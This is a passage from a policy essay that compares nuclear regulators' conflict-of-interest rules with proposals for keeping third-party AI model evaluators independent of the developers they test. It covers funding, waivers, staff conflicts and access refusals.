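Evaluators can reuse tools too. Fernhill might write biology questions for Oxbow and then reuse them for the institute. If the questions covered viruses but neglected toxins, both tests would miss the same danger, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. The NRC and a reactor company would have the same problem if they used the same flawed computer code. SecureBio gives developers only overall scores and withholds the answers to its private tests. These precautions make it harder for a developer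 to train a model to pass, but they can't reveal a subject that the test leaves out.

### Where the comparison breaks down

DOE's laboratories are publicly owned, and DOE must help when the NRC asks. A private evaluator such as Fernhill can turn the institute down, raise its prices or sell itself to a developer. On the other hand, Fernhill has no parent agency that promotes AI, and the institute can look for a replacement with entirely different backers.

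The NRC can also order a licensee to hand over information and refuse a license to an applicant that won't cooperate. Many AI evaluators need the developer's consent to get access, and developers can offer less than they promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argued that these agreements fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

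This dependence creates a loophole in the waiver rules that in effect lets Oxbow choose its own evaluator. Suppose the institute finds a second evaluator with no tie to Oxbow, but Oxbow refuses to give it access. Fernhill is then the only evaluator that can do the job, so the institute appears to have grounds for a waiver.

To close the loophole, the institute should not treat an evaluator as unavailable just because the developer refused it. It could instead report that it was unable to assess the model. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding so that developers gain nothing by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw a negative conclusion when a developer refuses access without a good reason.

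Personal conflicts are harder to resolve in AI as well. A large laboratory can often reassign an engineer who owns a vendor's shares, but a small evaluator may have nobody else with the right skills. Many AI experts hold equity in developers, and former employees of private developers may struggle to sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose any they hold. They would also let a developer's recent employees work on narrow technical tasks if a long waiting period would exclude too many people.

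Evaluators' own rules don't fully cover people who move between employers. Transluce's *Governance* dates AEF-1, a standard written by a network of evaluators, to December 4, 2025. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether anyone on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that this misses people who have just left a developer or hope to join one. During a METR assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the correct answer was still "no". METR appears to have disclosed the talks, though the question didn't cover them.

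The NRC's contractor rules have a similar gap. They restrict noncompetitive contracts with people who left the NRC in the past two years, but set no waiting period for an engineer who joins a contractor from a reactor vendor. The medical and scientific journals that Bak-Coleman cites are a better model. One of them, *PNAS*, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

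Several proposals would stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

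*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period. The plan's main weakness is that contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could stop paying.

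Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. A fund administrator would assign evaluators by rotation or competition and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, regardless of what they found. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they tested. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict but could not pick the replacement. This objection step is useful, and the NRC's laboratory procedure lacks one. Fernhill might still test Oxbow's models, but it would have much less reason to please Oxbow. It would have to please the fund administrator instead, which is an improvement as long as the administrator wants accurate results.

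The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single organization to support accreditation, funding and independence. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about funding. They think it might be better for insurers or regulators to pay auditors than for developers to do so, but they found little evidence on which arrangement works and called for more research. They do support accreditation, public registers of auditors' interests, and an oversight body that inspects auditors' work.

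Some of these safeguards are becoming law. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California passed two bills in September 2026. One lets evaluators apply for a state designation if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods, though developers don't have to use a designated evaluator. The other requires AI auditors to register by 2029. A bill introduced in Congress in July would go further, requiring large developers to be assessed every six months by organizations licensed through the Commerce Department.

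| Proposal | Closest nuclear equivalent | Important difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled or government-assigned funding | Licensees pay fees to the NRC, which chooses its own contractors | The NRC can compel payment; a voluntary fund can't |
| Rotation of evaluators | None | The NRC may choose a laboratory because of what it learned on earlier projects |
| Public register of interests | The NRC publishes approved waivers | The NRC doesn't have to publish laboratories' disclosures or its findings of no conflict |
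| Accreditation | DOE reviews each laboratory's objectivity at least every five years | DOE funds the laboratories and promotes nuclear energy; an accreditor could be independent |
| Waiting periods for staff | A contractor waits a year before doing the same work for a utility | The nuclear rule binds the company, not people who change jobs |

Evaluators' own proposals are more lenient than the NRC's rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the network behind AEF-1, sets standards for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have "other significant commercial business" with them, or make their pay depend on the findings. Fernhill could probably meet all three conditions, since Oxbow's $5 million pays for evaluations rather than other business. Under the letter's standards,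 Fernhill should also disclose and mitigate its conflicts, but the NRC's rules would normally bar it from the institute's job.

Bak-Coleman (2026) observes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the letter's model of evaluators inside companies resembles the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at nuclear plants. But resident inspectors are government employees, and a plant's owner can't replace them with a friendlier firm.

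### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the tests?

The best argument against applying the NRC's rules to AI is that almost everyone who understands frontier models has worked for a developer, holds shares in one or depends on one for access to its models. If the institute excluded them all, it might hire people who miss a real danger because they don't know how to look for it, which could be worse than relying on somewhat biased experts.

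But the NRC's rules exclude an evaluator from a particular job, not from the whole field. If there were six evaluators and six developers, and each evaluator worked for four of the developers, each developer would still have, on average, two evaluators with no tie to it. The real distribution may be less even, and the largest developers may have hired nearly every evaluator, so the institute would have to check. When the NRC looked for replacements for DOE's laboratories in 1998, it found at least one source with no apparent conflict in 17 of 28 technical areas.

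Biology should also be easier than some other subjects, because universities and public health laboratories employ many people who can recognize dangerous advice about pathogens. These experts may need help getting the most out of a model, but the institute could train its own staff to provide it. This would cost more than hiring Fernhill, and the results of the first few tests might be worse.

If no other evaluator is available, a published waiver at least discloses the conflict. Readers of OpenAI's first FrontierMath score had no such warning. But a waiver doesn't make Fernhill less dependent on Oxbow, and readers still can't tell how much to discount the results. Officials may also publish waivers instead of looking for another evaluator. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could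 protect AI companies more than the public, and routine waivers for a developer's favorite evaluator could have that effect.

The waiver should therefore state how much Oxbow pays Fernhill, which other evaluators the institute approached, and whether Oxbow refused any of them access. The institute should publish the outside reviewers' disagreements alongside the results, leaving out details that could help someone build a weapon. The waiver should expire when the test ends, so that the institute has to search for other evaluators again before it tests Oxbow's next model.
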